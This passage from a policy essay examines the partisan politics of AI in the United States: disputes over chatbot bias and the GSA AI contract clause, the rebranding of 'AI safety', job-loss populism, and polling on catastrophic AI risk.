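The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for other agencies, then wrote its own contract clause. It published a first draft in March 2026 and a second in June. Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies objected to parts of the second draft, including the "unbiased AI principles". According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, the final version took effect on October 19, and a formal rulemaking is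 still to come.

| Document | Vendor's duty on political slant | Does the duty mention DEI? |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order, July 2025 | Neutral answers, with an exception for judgments that users request or can readily discover | Yes |
| Budget office guidance, December 2025 | Same as the order | No |
| GSA draft, March 2026 | "Commercial efforts" to ensure neutral answers, without the order's exception | Yes |
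| GSA draft, June 2026 | Neutral answers, with no allowance for effort | No |
| GSA final clause, October 2026 | "Reasonable efforts" to prioritize accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity | No |

The March wording comes from GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), and the June changes from Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*. The final clause still lets the government test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and still requires vendors to supply documents about the "unbiased AI principles" on request.

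Most of the partisan language disappeared as officials turned the order into contract terms. Jessica Tillipman, a scholar of government procurement, thought the changes showed how unworkable the requirement was, according to FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*. A contract needs a clearer definition of "woke" AI than a president's criticism does, because the company signing it has to know which answers would violate it.

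### Who owns free speech

Some of the order's critics make the same complaint against Trump that Republicans made against Biden. Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, urged AI companies to resist the order soon after Trump signed it. Four digital rights and civil liberties groups, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Center for Democracy & Technology, sent GSA a joint letter criticizing the neutrality requirements.

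Corynne McSherry, the foundation's legal director, supports testing models for bias. But she worries that officials could label certain content "ideological" and then refuse to work with a company that allows it, FedScoop reported. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought that the final clause was much less open to political abuse than the earlier drafts, but that an administration with an agenda could still interpret it broadly.

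Supporters of the order can reply that the government is only a customer. A school can insist on buying accurate textbooks without censoring the publisher, and the order says the government should be "hesitant to regulate" AI models in the private market. This is a good defense as long as the conditions affect only what the government buys. It is weaker if vendors change the model everyone uses because a separate federal version would cost too much. It also does not cover the Federal Trade Commission's 2026 proposal on accuracy, which would apply to products sold to the public.

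A Republican bill illustrates the difficulty. In June 2026 Rep. Harriet Hageman introduced the Preventing AI Censorship Act, which would let Americans sue federal employees who push an AI company to alter answers because of the viewpoint they express. Her office's *Rep. Hageman Introduces Bill to Hold Federal Employees Accountable for AI Censorship* (2026) cites both the Biden administration's conduct and Trump's order as reasons for the bill. But an official who told a vendor to remove DEI from its answers might be doing what the bill forbids. Hageman would presumably reply that the official was removing a distortion, not a viewpoint, but a Biden official who asked for less biased answers could have given the same defense.

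Politicians in both parties therefore agree that the government should not dictate political opinions to chatbots, but disagree about who has been doing it. This is consistent with free speech being a valence issue, one on which the parties share a goal but blame different people for violating it. Republicans are more strongly associated with complaints about "woke" companies and Biden officials, but that is much narrower than being seen as the party of free speech.

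### What the public wants chatbots to do

Ordinary Americans were less divided than their politicians about what AI companies should filter or correct. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?*, surveyed 1,756 Americans and 1,800 Germans in March 2024, within weeks of the Gemini episode. Respondents rated the importance of four goals when choosing an AI service, from 1 (not important at all) to 7 (very important).

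| Goal | Average, US | Average, Germany | Difference for US Democrats | Change per step toward "conservative", US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate and reliable answers | 6.02 | 5.14 | +0.04 | −0.05 |
| No illegal, dangerous or harmful content | 5.65 | 5.29 | +0.16 | −0.04 |
| Less bias, fair treatment of groups | 5.54 | 4.75 | +0.05 | −0.11 |
| Promotion of positive social values | 4.55 | 4.43 | +0.26 | +0.02 |

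The last two columns come from statistical models that also account for age, gender, education, use of AI and support for free speech. "Democrats" includes people who lean toward the party, and the models compare them with everyone else, including independents. In the combined data from both countries, supporters of the Democratic Party and of Germany's Greens rated all four goals higher than other people did. Among Americans alone, party had a statistically significant relationship only with ratings of promoting social values. Ideology was significantly related to ratings of accuracy and, more strongly, to ratings of reducing bias.

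Party and ideology overlap, so this comparison combines them. Ideology ran from 1 (liberal) to 7 (conservative). The models predict that a Democrat at 2 would rate reducing bias about 0.5 points higher (0.05 + 4 × 0.11) than an otherwise similar non-Democrat at 6, and preventing harmful content about 0.3 points higher (0.16 + 4 × 0.04). Both differences are small on a seven-point scale. Women rated preventing harmful content about 0.7 points higher than men did, a larger difference than the one for party and ideology combined.

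In the American sample, support for free speech had no significant connection with support for either preventing harmful content or reducing bias. If most people had regarded content filters as censorship, those who cared most about free speech should have liked them least. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch suggest that people may not think of a chatbot's output as speech the way they think of a person's post. If so, complaints about slanted answers may persuade the public less than complaints about deleted posts, even though politicians call both censorship. However, the survey asked what people wanted from a product, and they might answer differently about a government requirement. It also took place more than a year before Trump's order.

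A later experiment found that Democrats and Republicans react similarly to the suggestion that a chatbot is biased against them. For *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) recruited 2,144 Americans in December 2025 and January 2026. Each held at least one economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control is beneficial or that tax cuts pay for themselves. Each person discussed one such belief with ChatGPT over three rounds of messages, and ChatGPT tried to change their mind while staying truthful.

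Before the conversation, a control group saw a blank screen. A second group read that AI models can have biases, which companies try to correct, but not which way those biases lean. People in the other two groups read that ChatGPT's training data favored sources from the party they opposed. One of these groups also read about the possible political ties of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and saw a photograph of him with Trump if they were Democrats or with Nancy Pelosi if they were Republicans.

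In the control group, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by an average of 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.86 points among people who received the warning with the photograph, so that warning reduced persuasion by 28% (95% confidence interval, 16% to 40%). The warning without the photograph reduced persuasion by 23%. In the control group, 34.4% of people abandoned the belief altogether, compared with 22.1% of those who received the warning with the photograph.

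Republicans in the control group were more likely than Democrats to think that ChatGPT was biased against their party, as expected after years of complaints about "woke" AI. The warnings increased this suspicion in both parties, and the difference between them was no longer significant. The warnings reduced persuasion slightly more among Democrats, but that difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.40). Democrats who thought that ChatGPT favored Republicans became just as resistant to persuasion. The complaint about slant is associated with Republicans mainly because they have heard it and made it more often.

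People who received the stronger warning wrote more and argued more, which looks more like motivated reasoning than a mental shortcut. The warning also made them discount accurate information, since ChatGPT was defending the consensus among economists. Politicians who accuse a chatbot of bias may therefore make their supporters harder to correct, whether or not the accusation is fair. But ChatGPT kept about 72% of its persuasive effect, and the experiment did not test whether repeated attacks by well-known politicians would reduce it further.

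Despite these results, complaints of left-wing slant have some basis. DiGiuseppe and Robison cite several studies that found such a slant in chatbots' answers to American political questions. In one, by Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall, Democrats as well as Republicans judged many of the answers to lean left.

### How "safety" came to sound like censorship

Social media companies call the teams that remove abusive or illegal posts "trust and safety" teams. AI companies also used "safety" for the filters that stop a chatbot from producing slurs or sexual material. Researchers who worried about catastrophic risk had for years used "AI safety" to mean keeping powerful systems from causing disasters. A chatbot may give nearly the same apology when it refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent as when it refuses to tell a joke about women, and the company may attribute both refusals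 to safety.

Others also combined the two meanings. When Jungherr and Rauchfleisch asked about "illegal, dangerous, or harmful content", they meant everything from weapons and engineered pathogens to breaches of privacy and copyright. GSA's March 2026 draft would have prohibited AI systems from refusing government requests on the basis of a vendor's "discretionary policies". The ban would have covered refusals based on the danger of a weapon as well as those based on political sensitivity.

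The Biden administration's voluntary agreements with AI companies had also combined both kinds of work. The 16 companies that signed them in 2023 and 2024 promised to test their models for biological and cybersecurity risks, and to study how to avoid harmful bias and discrimination. Jordan sent his letters about censorship to the same 16 companies, so his staff probably started from the list of signatories. That would also explain why Musk's xAI, which had not signed, received no letter.

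Some free speech advocates had warned about this use of the word earlier. In *Written Testimony of Greg Lukianoff*, Lukianoff (2024), who heads a nonpartisan free speech organization, warned the House subcommittee investigating censorship that officials might restrict speech in the name of "safety" or "alignment" (making AI systems act as people intend). He testified two weeks before the Gemini pictures became news, and the subcommittee quoted his warning in its December 2024 report on AI. Researchers who study loss of control treat alignment as a technical problem, but in the report it appeared as a possible excuse for censorship.

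The language of federal standards changed soon after Trump returned to office. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and promised to keep American AI free from ideological bias and censorship. In March, Wired reported that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which publishes voluntary technical standards, had changed its agreement with outside partners of the AI Safety Institute. The new version no longer mentioned "AI safety", "responsible AI" or "AI fairness", and it made "reducing ideological bias" a priority. In July the White House's AI Action Plan told NIST to delete references to misinformation, DEI and climate change from its guide to managing AI risks.

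On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration had created within NIST in 2023, would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he said that for too long, "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security."

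This was an odd description of the institute, which was best known for testing whether new models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. It had also worked on labeling AI-generated content, which is closer to the disputes over moderation. The tests continued after the institute was renamed, and FedScoop judged that the new center's main role was more or less the same. Its evaluations would focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025).

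### A shared word or a change of government

One explanation is that the party label spread from content moderation to other AI risks because both were called "safety". Republicans had come to hear the word as a euphemism for content moderation, so they distrusted it even where it referred to biological weapons. The changes at NIST fit this explanation best, because officials removed "safety" and "fairness" from the same document and added "ideological bias". That suggests they saw the two removed words as parts of one political program. It would also explain why the government dropped the word "safety" but kept the tests.

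However, the renaming could easily have happened without any confusion over the word. Lutnick complained about regulation as well as censorship, and the center's new duties included resisting "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. Carvao (2025) interpreted the change as a shift of emphasis from safety to "secure innovation". New administrations also like to rename their predecessors' projects and would have reason to keep useful tests, so the tests' survival is equally consistent with ordinary rebranding.

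Britain's center-left Labour government dropped the word "safety" before the Trump administration did, renaming its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It can hardly have been reacting to a Republican label at home. But it said the institute would concentrate on serious risks such as weapons and cyberattacks, and not on bias or freedom of speech. British officials apparently also thought "safety" had come to cover two different subjects, and wanted to separate them.

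The word "safety" clearly had two meanings, and Republican officials sometimes treated both kinds of safety work as censorship. This may have contributed to the renaming, but hostility to regulation and a change of government could have been enough on their own. There is also little sign that ordinary voters associated safety with censorship by 2024. The Americans in Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's survey were not clearly divided by party over preventing dangerous content, although the question did not use the word "safety".

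## Job loss as a populist concern

The party labels on AI bias and AI censorship each refer to one side of American politics, but "populist" describes a style that both parties use. The claim that billionaires are building machines to replace workers could come from Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator from Vermont, or Josh Hawley, a conservative Republican senator from Missouri.

A warning about job loss isn't always populist. An economist can predict that AI will eliminate clerical jobs and recommend retraining without accusing an elite of anything. In April 2026 the writer Jasmine Sun defined "AI populism" as a worldview that treats AI as "an elite political project to be resisted", however useful it may be. The blogger precariatmusings replied in *The anti-AI backlash is an anti-elite backlash* that most people have not formed a new worldview about AI. If so, the anger is mostly older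 than AI, and politicians in either party could use it. Rebecca Lissner, a former adviser to the Biden administration, predicted in February 2026 that discontent with AI could become a "potent populist political force" for whichever party took it up, according to Fortune (2026).

### Sanders and the owners of AI

Bernie Sanders blames the people who own AI companies. In the findings of his *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (March 2026), he quotes Elon Musk's prediction that AI and robots will replace all jobs, and gives Musk's wealth as $826.6 billion. He lists Jeff Bezos's fortune next to Amazon's reported plans to replace at least 600,000 warehouse workers with robots. Most of his evidence that AI will destroy jobs therefore comes from the executives he accuses, which makes it awkward for them to dispute.

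The bill would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centers until Congress passed laws to prevent AI from displacing workers and to share the industry's wealth with the public. Those laws would also have to protect consumers from higher electricity bills, guarantee union jobs at new data centers, and require companies to get federal approval before releasing AI products. The bill also cites warnings that AI could wipe out humanity.

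In June 2026 Sanders introduced a second bill, the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which would give the public half of the largest AI companies. He said that a "handful of Big Tech oligarchs" should not determine the future of AI, according to his Senate office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. The companies would pay a one-time 50% tax in stock. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders argues that the tax is fair because AI is built on humanity's collective knowledge. Americans would receive dividends of $1,000, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders files bill proposing 50% public ownership of US AI firms*.

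*A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a proposal by three House Democrats, Greg Casar, Valerie Foushee and Sara Jacobs, for a tax that would rise with unemployment and pay for jobs in areas such as construction and child care. While unemployment was 5% or less, a large AI company would owe either 2% of the value of its tokens (the small units of data that AI models process) or 3% of its revenue from AI services, whichever was higher. For example, a company with tokens worth $10 billion and AI revenue of $8 billion would owe $240 million, which is 3% of that revenue, because 2% of its tokens' value is only $200 million.

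### Hawley, Bannon and DeSantis

Hawley describes the culprit much as Sanders does. In a September 2025 speech, he said AI was working "against the working man, his liberty and his worth" and helping to install "a rich and powerful elite". But his main proposal on jobs is far more modest. In November 2025, he and Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia, introduced a bill to make large companies and federal agencies report layoffs caused by AI to the Department of Labor. Jacobs co-introduced a House bill with the same central requirement.

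Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, warned in May 2025 that AI would wipe out many of the entry-level office jobs that people under 30 rely on. He expected this to become a major issue in the 2028 presidential election. Bannon also campaigned against preemption, meaning a federal law that would stop states from regulating AI.

Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, also opposes preemption, and in November 2025 he called it a subsidy to Big Tech. The harms he listed then included censorship, apps that prey on children, and data centers' use of power and water, but not job loss. His later proposal for a Florida AI "bill of rights" failed. Jobs are a smaller part of his populist complaint than of Hawley's or Bannon's.

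In late 2025 the Daily Herald described a growing group of Republicans, including DeSantis, Hawley and Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, who argued that AI's rapid growth could undermine their party's populist appeal. Trump, meanwhile, was citing the billions of dollars invested in AI as proof that his economic plan worked. Republican populists, unlike Bernie Sanders, therefore have to criticize an industry that their own president promotes.

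| Politicians | Culprit | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders | Billionaires who own AI companies | A pause on data centers, public ownership of half of the largest companies |
| Casar, Foushee and Jacobs | AI companies that profit from other people's work | A tax that rises with unemployment and pays for new jobs |
| Hawley | A "rich and powerful elite" | Reports of layoffs caused by AI |
| DeSantis | Big Tech, and federal politicians who would shield it from state laws | State safeguards |
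| Banks and Husted (Republicans), Hassan and Hickenlooper (Democrats) | Nobody in particular | Better layoff data and job forecasts, a study of rapid retraining |

The left and the right blame similar culprits but propose different remedies. The left-wing bills would take money or stock from AI companies and give it to the public. Hawley's bill would make companies disclose what they are doing, and DeSantis would let states decide what to restrict. The AI Workforce PREPARE Act, in the last row, identifies no culprit and has support from both parties.

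Hawley's bill is also a partial exception to the pattern in votes on algorithmic bias, where Republicans objected to reporting duties on private employers. It would require companies to report layoffs, but not applicants' race. One senator is weak evidence about a party, but he shows that a Republican who opposes some kinds of reporting can favor others.

Even public ownership may not stay a left-wing idea. Tom's Hardware reported that Vice President JD Vance said Trump also supports giving Americans a stake in AI companies but prefers "pre-distribution" to handing out cash. According to Osmonbekov, Sam Altman of OpenAI met Sanders in June and agreed that the public should have a stake. If Trump proposed his own version, listeners could no longer infer a speaker's party from their support for the idea.

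### Four beliefs about AI and work

Before either party had said much about AI and jobs, Republican voters were somewhat more likely to see AI as a threat to workers. For *Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, Borwein, Magistro and colleagues (2026) surveyed 3,025 Americans and 3,031 Canadians in November 2023. Participants watched a short video about ChatGPT, then answered eight questions about how a company's adoption of such a system would affect its profits, demand for its products, their quality and price, workers' skills, inequality between workers in the same occupation, wages and hiring.

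The researchers used latent class analysis, a statistical method that sorts people into groups with similar patterns of answers. They chose four groups, partly because adding more improved the model's fit less and less.

| Group | Share of respondents | What they expect from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Substituters | 37.5% | It replaces workers' skills, lowers wages and hiring, makes products worse and dearer, and benefits only companies |
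| Complementers | 33.5% | It makes workers better at their jobs and improves products, although prices rise and hiring falls |
| Uncertains | 17% | They mostly answer "don't know" |
| Skeptics | 12% | It makes little difference to anything |

Even the most optimistic group tended to expect less hiring. The main disagreement was over whether AI would help workers who kept their jobs and whether anyone besides companies would gain.

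American Substituters were more likely than Complementers to have voted for Trump in 2020 and less likely to have voted for Biden. In Canada, Substituters were more likely than Complementers to have voted for the New Democratic Party, a left-wing party with ties to labor unions. The same belief about AI was therefore associated with the right in the United States and the left in Canada. Borwein and colleagues connect this to the parties' supporters, since Complementers were more often young, urban and university-educated, and such people tend to vote for the Democrats in the United States and the Liberals in Canada.

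Participants also chose up to three of ten policies for managing the downsides of technology. Regulating AI and retraining workers were the most popular in every group. Substituters were more likely than Complementers to choose taxing AI, regulating it, and reducing immigration, especially of low-skilled workers. Complementers were more likely to choose education and retraining. They were also more likely to choose restricting trade, which suggests that Substituters do not simply want protection from every economic threat.

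The participants came from an opt-in online panel, and the researchers did not weight the results to match the population, so the shares are approximate. Differences in education and race may partly explain the connection with voting, since Black respondents were more often Complementers and most Black Americans vote Democratic.

### How Democrats became the more pessimistic party

Republicans were also more pessimistic than Democrats in 2024, when the Pew Research Center asked how AI would affect the number of jobs over the next 20 years. By June 2026, Democrats were more pessimistic (Pew Research Center, 2026).

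| Expected effect over 20 years | Democrats, 2024 | Democrats, 2026 | Republicans, 2024 | Republicans, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer jobs | 58% | 75% | 70% | 68% |
| Not much difference | 16% | 8% | 13% | 11% |
| More jobs | 7% | 4% | 4% | 7% |
| No opinion given (remainder) | 19% | 13% | 13% | 14% |

Each party's figures include independents who lean toward it. The share of Democrats who expected fewer jobs rose by 17 points. The share who thought AI would not make much difference fell by about half that amount, and the share with no opinion fell by six points. Few Democrats had been optimistic before, so the shift toward pessimism came mostly from these two groups.

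The gap between the parties' supporters reversed, from 12 points in 2024 to 7 points in the other direction. The two groups are closer together than they were, so this is not polarization. About seven in ten Americans now expect job losses, and Quinnipiac University (2026) found almost the same figure in March, when 70% said that AI was likely to reduce job opportunities. The concern may be starting to sound more Democratic, but many non-Democrats share it.

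The gap is similar when people consider their own work. In May 2026, 40% of Democrats and 32% of Republicans expected AI to harm their careers and wages, according to Axios' *GOP embraces AI over Dems* (2026). The parties also switched places on Pew's measure of general concern about AI.

### Why the order reversed

One explanation is that a Republican now holds the White House. Americans tend to become more optimistic about the economy when their party wins the presidency and more pessimistic when it loses. Democrats made their 2024 forecasts under Biden and their 2026 forecasts under Trump.

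The change of president may have affected Republicans' answers too, even though they hardly moved. News about AI probably made everyone more pessimistic over the same two years, as executives predicted large job losses, and this could have offset the president's effect among Republicans. Suppose the news raised pessimism by *c* points in both parties, and the change of president raised it by *p* points among Democrats and lowered it by *p* among Republicans. Then *c* + *p* = 17 and *c* − *p* = −2, so *c* is 7.5 and *p* is 9.5. These figures are only an illustration, because the president's effect need not have been equal in both parties.

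A second explanation is that people followed partisan cues about AI itself. Trump embraced the industry while Democrats proposed taxing it, and Axios suggests that his support may be reassuring Republicans. The two explanations are hard to separate because Trump is both the president and the main source of Republican cues. However, Pew asked about the next 20 years, which will include five presidential elections, so the current president's party is a less natural reason for the forecast than a cue about AI.

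Differences among Trump voters are consistent with voters following cues. Politico's *Job losses, China threats split GOP on Trump's AI agenda* reports a May 2026 poll in which 42% of Trump voters who identified with his MAGA movement thought AI would eliminate more jobs than it created, compared with 51% of his other voters. But the MAGA voters were presumably also more confident about the economy under Trump, so the poll cannot rule out the first explanation.

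Occupation is a third possibility. Democrats are more likely to have office jobs that involve tasks AI can do. *The Politics of AI*, by Bloom and Makridis, uses Gallup surveys of workers and finds that 30.1% of Democrats and 25% of Republicans used AI frequently at work in early 2026. The difference was not statistically significant after accounting for education, and among people in the same occupations and industries, Republicans used AI slightly more. The party gap in AI use at work therefore comes mainly from the jobs people have.

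Occupation alone can't explain the reversal after 2024, because Democrats already worked in office jobs when they were less pessimistic than Republicans. Exposure could still have mattered if AI's progress made office workers notice a risk they had overlooked. But Toscano and Stone (2026), in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, found that college-educated voters were much less worried than others about losing their own jobs to AI within two years. Brookings, which mapped exposure by county and state, also warns that high exposure in Democratic areas does not show that anxiety about automation is winning votes for Democrats.

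Axios also mentions age, since young people lean left and worry about entry-level jobs. In its poll, 42% of Gen Z expected AI to harm the jobs and wages of people like them, compared with 33% to 39% of older generations, a difference of at most nine points. Even if Gen Z's share of Democrats were 10 percentage points higher than its share of Republicans, age would explain less than one point of the eight-point partisan gap.

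Cues and the change of president together are the most likely reason the parties moved apart from their 2024 positions, while executives' warnings and AI's progress probably made people more pessimistic in general. Interviewing the same people repeatedly would test this better. *Mapping the Mindsets* (Magistro, 2026) describes a new two-year project to track Americans' beliefs about AI at work, which could show how the four groups change.

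### Job warnings without a party

Job loss is a widespread fear, so politicians might expect to win support by talking about it. An experiment from late 2024 suggests that talking about job loss changes what people want from government more easily than it moves them to act. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy.

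Only 24% of survey respondents knew that systems such as ChatGPT work by prediction. In the control group, 66% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, 64% wanted politicians to intervene, and 45% were willing to sign a petition about AI and automation.

Before answering the questions about policy and petitions, the other participants read a short speech by an invented politician with no party. The optimistic version promised higher productivity, new jobs and policies to promote AI. The pessimistic version predicted fewer jobs, lower wages and worse conditions, and promised to protect workers. It also warned that "tech tycoons" would take most of the benefits, which made it mildly populist. The balanced version mentioned both possibilities and promised to promote AI while protecting workers. Participants had to answer questions about the speech correctly before continuing.

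Participants then said whether politicians should intervene and gave reasons. They could also choose an optimistic, balanced or pessimistic petition on Change.org, or none. The table shows how each speech changed the results, in percentage points, compared with no speech.

| Outcome | Optimistic speech | Balanced speech | Pessimistic speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants politicians to intervene | −2.6 | +4.0 | +6.7 |
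| Mentions job losses as a reason | −2.9 | +5.5 | +12.1 |
| Willing to sign any petition | −3.0 | −3.5 | +0.8 |
| Chooses the optimistic petition | −1.3 | −3.4 | −0.9 |
| Chooses the balanced petition | +0.6 | +1.3 | +0.8 |
| Chooses the pessimistic petition | −2.3 | −1.4 | +0.9 |

All six effects in the first two rows are statistically significant, but only four in the petition rows are. The optimistic and balanced speeches both reduced willingness to sign anything. The optimistic speech also reduced support for the pessimistic petition, and the balanced speech reduced support for the optimistic one. The pessimistic speech had no significant effect on any petition.

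Warnings about job loss increased demand for government action but did not make people more willing to sign. This evidence supports a weaker conclusion than Battiston and colleagues' conclusion that politicizing AI reduces mobilization. The American results are similar. The optimistic and balanced speeches each reduced willingness to sign by 5.1 points, while the pessimistic speech raised it by a statistically insignificant 2.4 points.

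They also conclude that the speeches reduced polarization, which is surprising because economic shocks such as import competition have often polarized voters. They measured polarization by how often people chose the optimistic or pessimistic petition instead of the balanced one, which doesn't capture the distance between Democrats and Republicans. Among people willing to sign, the optimistic speech raised the balanced petition's share by 3.9 points and the balanced speech raised it by 6.1, while the pessimistic speech had no significant effect. The speeches' effects did not differ significantly between people on the left, in the center and on the right.

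The speeches also tended to weaken people's existing beliefs. The pessimistic one raised concern about jobs mostly among people who had been optimistic, and the optimistic one lowered it among people who had been pessimistic. We would expect this if most people had no firm view and no party to follow. In experiments by Druckman and colleagues, people who saw no party cue sided with the stronger argument.

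Some groups did become more polarized, including people over 65, people who were neither working nor studying, and people whose occupations were highly exposed to AI. Among those over 65, the pessimistic speech increased willingness to sign by 6.7 points and support for the pessimistic petition by 7.7 points. A politician might therefore be able to mobilize older voters over job loss, even though most of them have little to fear for their own jobs. But the researchers examined many groups, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

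Signing a petition is also a limited test of political action. Only about 3% of participants signed one on Change.org. Of those, 52% chose the balanced petition, 36% the pessimistic one and 12% the optimistic one, but the researchers could not link the signatures to the speeches. In a follow-up with 2,991 participants about two months later, the effects on policy preferences had disappeared.

The experiment ended just before the 2024 presidential election, when party leaders seldom mentioned AI. It shows how people react to a stranger's speech about jobs, but not how they would react if Sanders or Trump gave it. The researchers thought their findings helped explain why politicians avoided the subject. By the summer of 2026, however, candidates in both parties in the United States were debating AI's effects on work.

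### Republican voters between Trump and the populists

Many Republican voters agree more with Hawley than with Trump about AI and its makers. Toscano and Stone surveyed almost 6,200 Americans for the Institute for Family Studies, a research organization that opposes preemption. They showed people statements by public figures without naming the speakers. Among voters nationally, 44% agreed with Hawley's statement about the working man, while 35% agreed with a call by David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, to cut red tape for AI companies. Only 32% agreed with the investor Marc Andreessen that AI may be the best thing our civilization has ever created. Pope Leo XIV's statement that AI's builders need moral discernment drew the most agreement, at 60%.

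The statements were anonymous, so people could not base their answers on which party leader had made them. The results suggest that Hawley's language appeals to people even without his name attached, but the statements covered different subjects, so the results do not show whether people liked the populist parts. A better test would show everyone the same words, telling some people that they came from Hawley and others that they came from Sanders. If Republicans agreed only when they thought Hawley had said them, the speaker would matter more than the populism.

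In the same survey, 76% of voters wanted the federal government to make employers report layoffs caused by AI, as Hawley proposes. Only 27% were fairly or very worried about losing their own jobs to AI within two years, and 47% were not worried at all. Another 2% said that AI had already taken their jobs, but Toscano and Stone caution that people may be wrong about why they were laid off.

The survey also tested whether AI could lose Republican candidates votes. Respondents were each told one position of a hypothetical candidate from one party and asked whether it made them more or less likely to support that candidate. In states that Trump had won easily, his voters were less likely to support Republicans who backed preemption. Republican voters in strongly Democratic states were more likely to support such candidates, and Republican voters nationwide were fairly neutral. The Institute for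 Family Studies' *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism* calls rapid AI development a "political loser" for Republicans, especially in red states. The evidence for that is strongest on preemption, since backing faster permits for power plants that supply data centers brought a very small penalty in red states at most. The institute had also found strong opposition to preemption among both parties' voters in three 2025 polls, but people who dislike a policy may still vote for a candidate who supports it.

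Politico's May 2026 poll found a similar gap between Trump and his voters. Only 13% of his voters wanted the federal government to leave AI to the market, while about three in four wanted either strict rules or broad principles. They were evenly divided, 42% to 42%, on whether AI's benefits outweighed its risks.

Competition with China also divided Trump voters. Asked to choose, 54% of those outside MAGA preferred safe and well-regulated AI even if China developed it faster. MAGA voters split evenly, with 42% choosing safety and 42% choosing speed even if it meant fewer safeguards. A nationalist who worries about jobs can easily support a tax on imports, because it hurts foreign companies. Restricting AI would protect some American workers but might weaken an industry in which the United States leads.

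In *Who Can Assert Ownership Over Automation?*, Borwein, Bonikowski and colleagues (2024) showed people in ten countries excerpts from speeches by candidates who promised to protect workers. Some candidates blamed job losses on automation and AI, and others blamed offshoring or changes in what consumers buy. Some speeches also used populist or ethno-nationalist language. Promises to protect workers from technology won less support than promises about the other causes, which may be one reason that populists have usually blamed lost jobs on trade and immigration instead of technology. Workers who felt threatened by technology liked the candidates with or without populist language, so a politician may not need to attack an elite to reach them.

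Borwein, Magistro and colleagues warn in a 2026 article that Republican leaders could redirect worries about AI toward immigration. Many Republican voters believe that AI replaces workers, and in 2023 people with that belief were more likely to support limits on immigration. Such a message would make job loss sound like a Republican concern because the proposed remedy, limiting immigration, is associated with the party, even though Democrats now expect more job loss than Republicans do.

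## Whether catastrophic AI risk already has a party label

Linking catastrophic AI risk to bias, censorship or job loss can make it more partisan only if it starts out less partisan than those issues. In the spring of 2025, Democrats were only slightly more likely than Republicans to fear an AI catastrophe. By the fall of 2026 the difference seemed larger, and President Trump had called the warnings a Democratic hoax. Many Republican voters still took the danger seriously, but they were less willing than Democrats to slow AI down because of it.

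### Fear of catastrophe

A University of Massachusetts Amherst poll in April 2025 found that 60% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans believed AI will threaten the future of humanity (Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues, 2025). Later pollsters asked about similar dangers in different words. In March 2026 YouGov asked whether people were concerned that some technology, not necessarily AI, would end the human race, and in July the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) asked how risky AI was for society.

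Three more polls followed in the fall. Politico asked 2,064 adults to rate the risk that AI would destroy humanity, and Blaze News (2026) reported the answers by 2024 vote. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) describes a poll taken a few days later. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* covers an October poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos.

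| Belief | Date | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI will threaten the future of humanity | April 2025 | 60% | 53% | 7 |
| Concerned that a technology will end the human race | March 2026 | 46% | 37% | 9 |
| AI is at least somewhat risky for society | July 2026 | 85% | 84% | 1 |
| At least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity | September 13–15, 2026 | 72% | 61% | 11 |
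| The risks of AI are very serious | September 18–21, 2026 | 53% | 29% | 24 |
| High risk of human extinction from the growth of AI | October 2026 | 40% | 24% | 16 |

The figures for September 13–15 compare Harris voters with Trump voters, not Democrats with Republicans. In each group, 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. More Harris voters than Trump voters saw a significant risk (26% to 17%), while similar shares saw a moderate one (29% and 27%). Among all adults, 63% saw at least a moderate risk.

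Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also found that 73% of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. More of them worried about people using AI to harm humanity (52%) than about AI agents doing so on their own (33%). Campaigns against AI catastrophe often focus on loss of control, the less common of the two fears.

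Few people treat the danger as urgent, however. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters by the magazine The Argument (2026), 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. If Zaller is right that most people answer pollsters with whatever comes to mind, party leaders should find it fairly easy to change an opinion that people think about so rarely.

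### Control, pace and China

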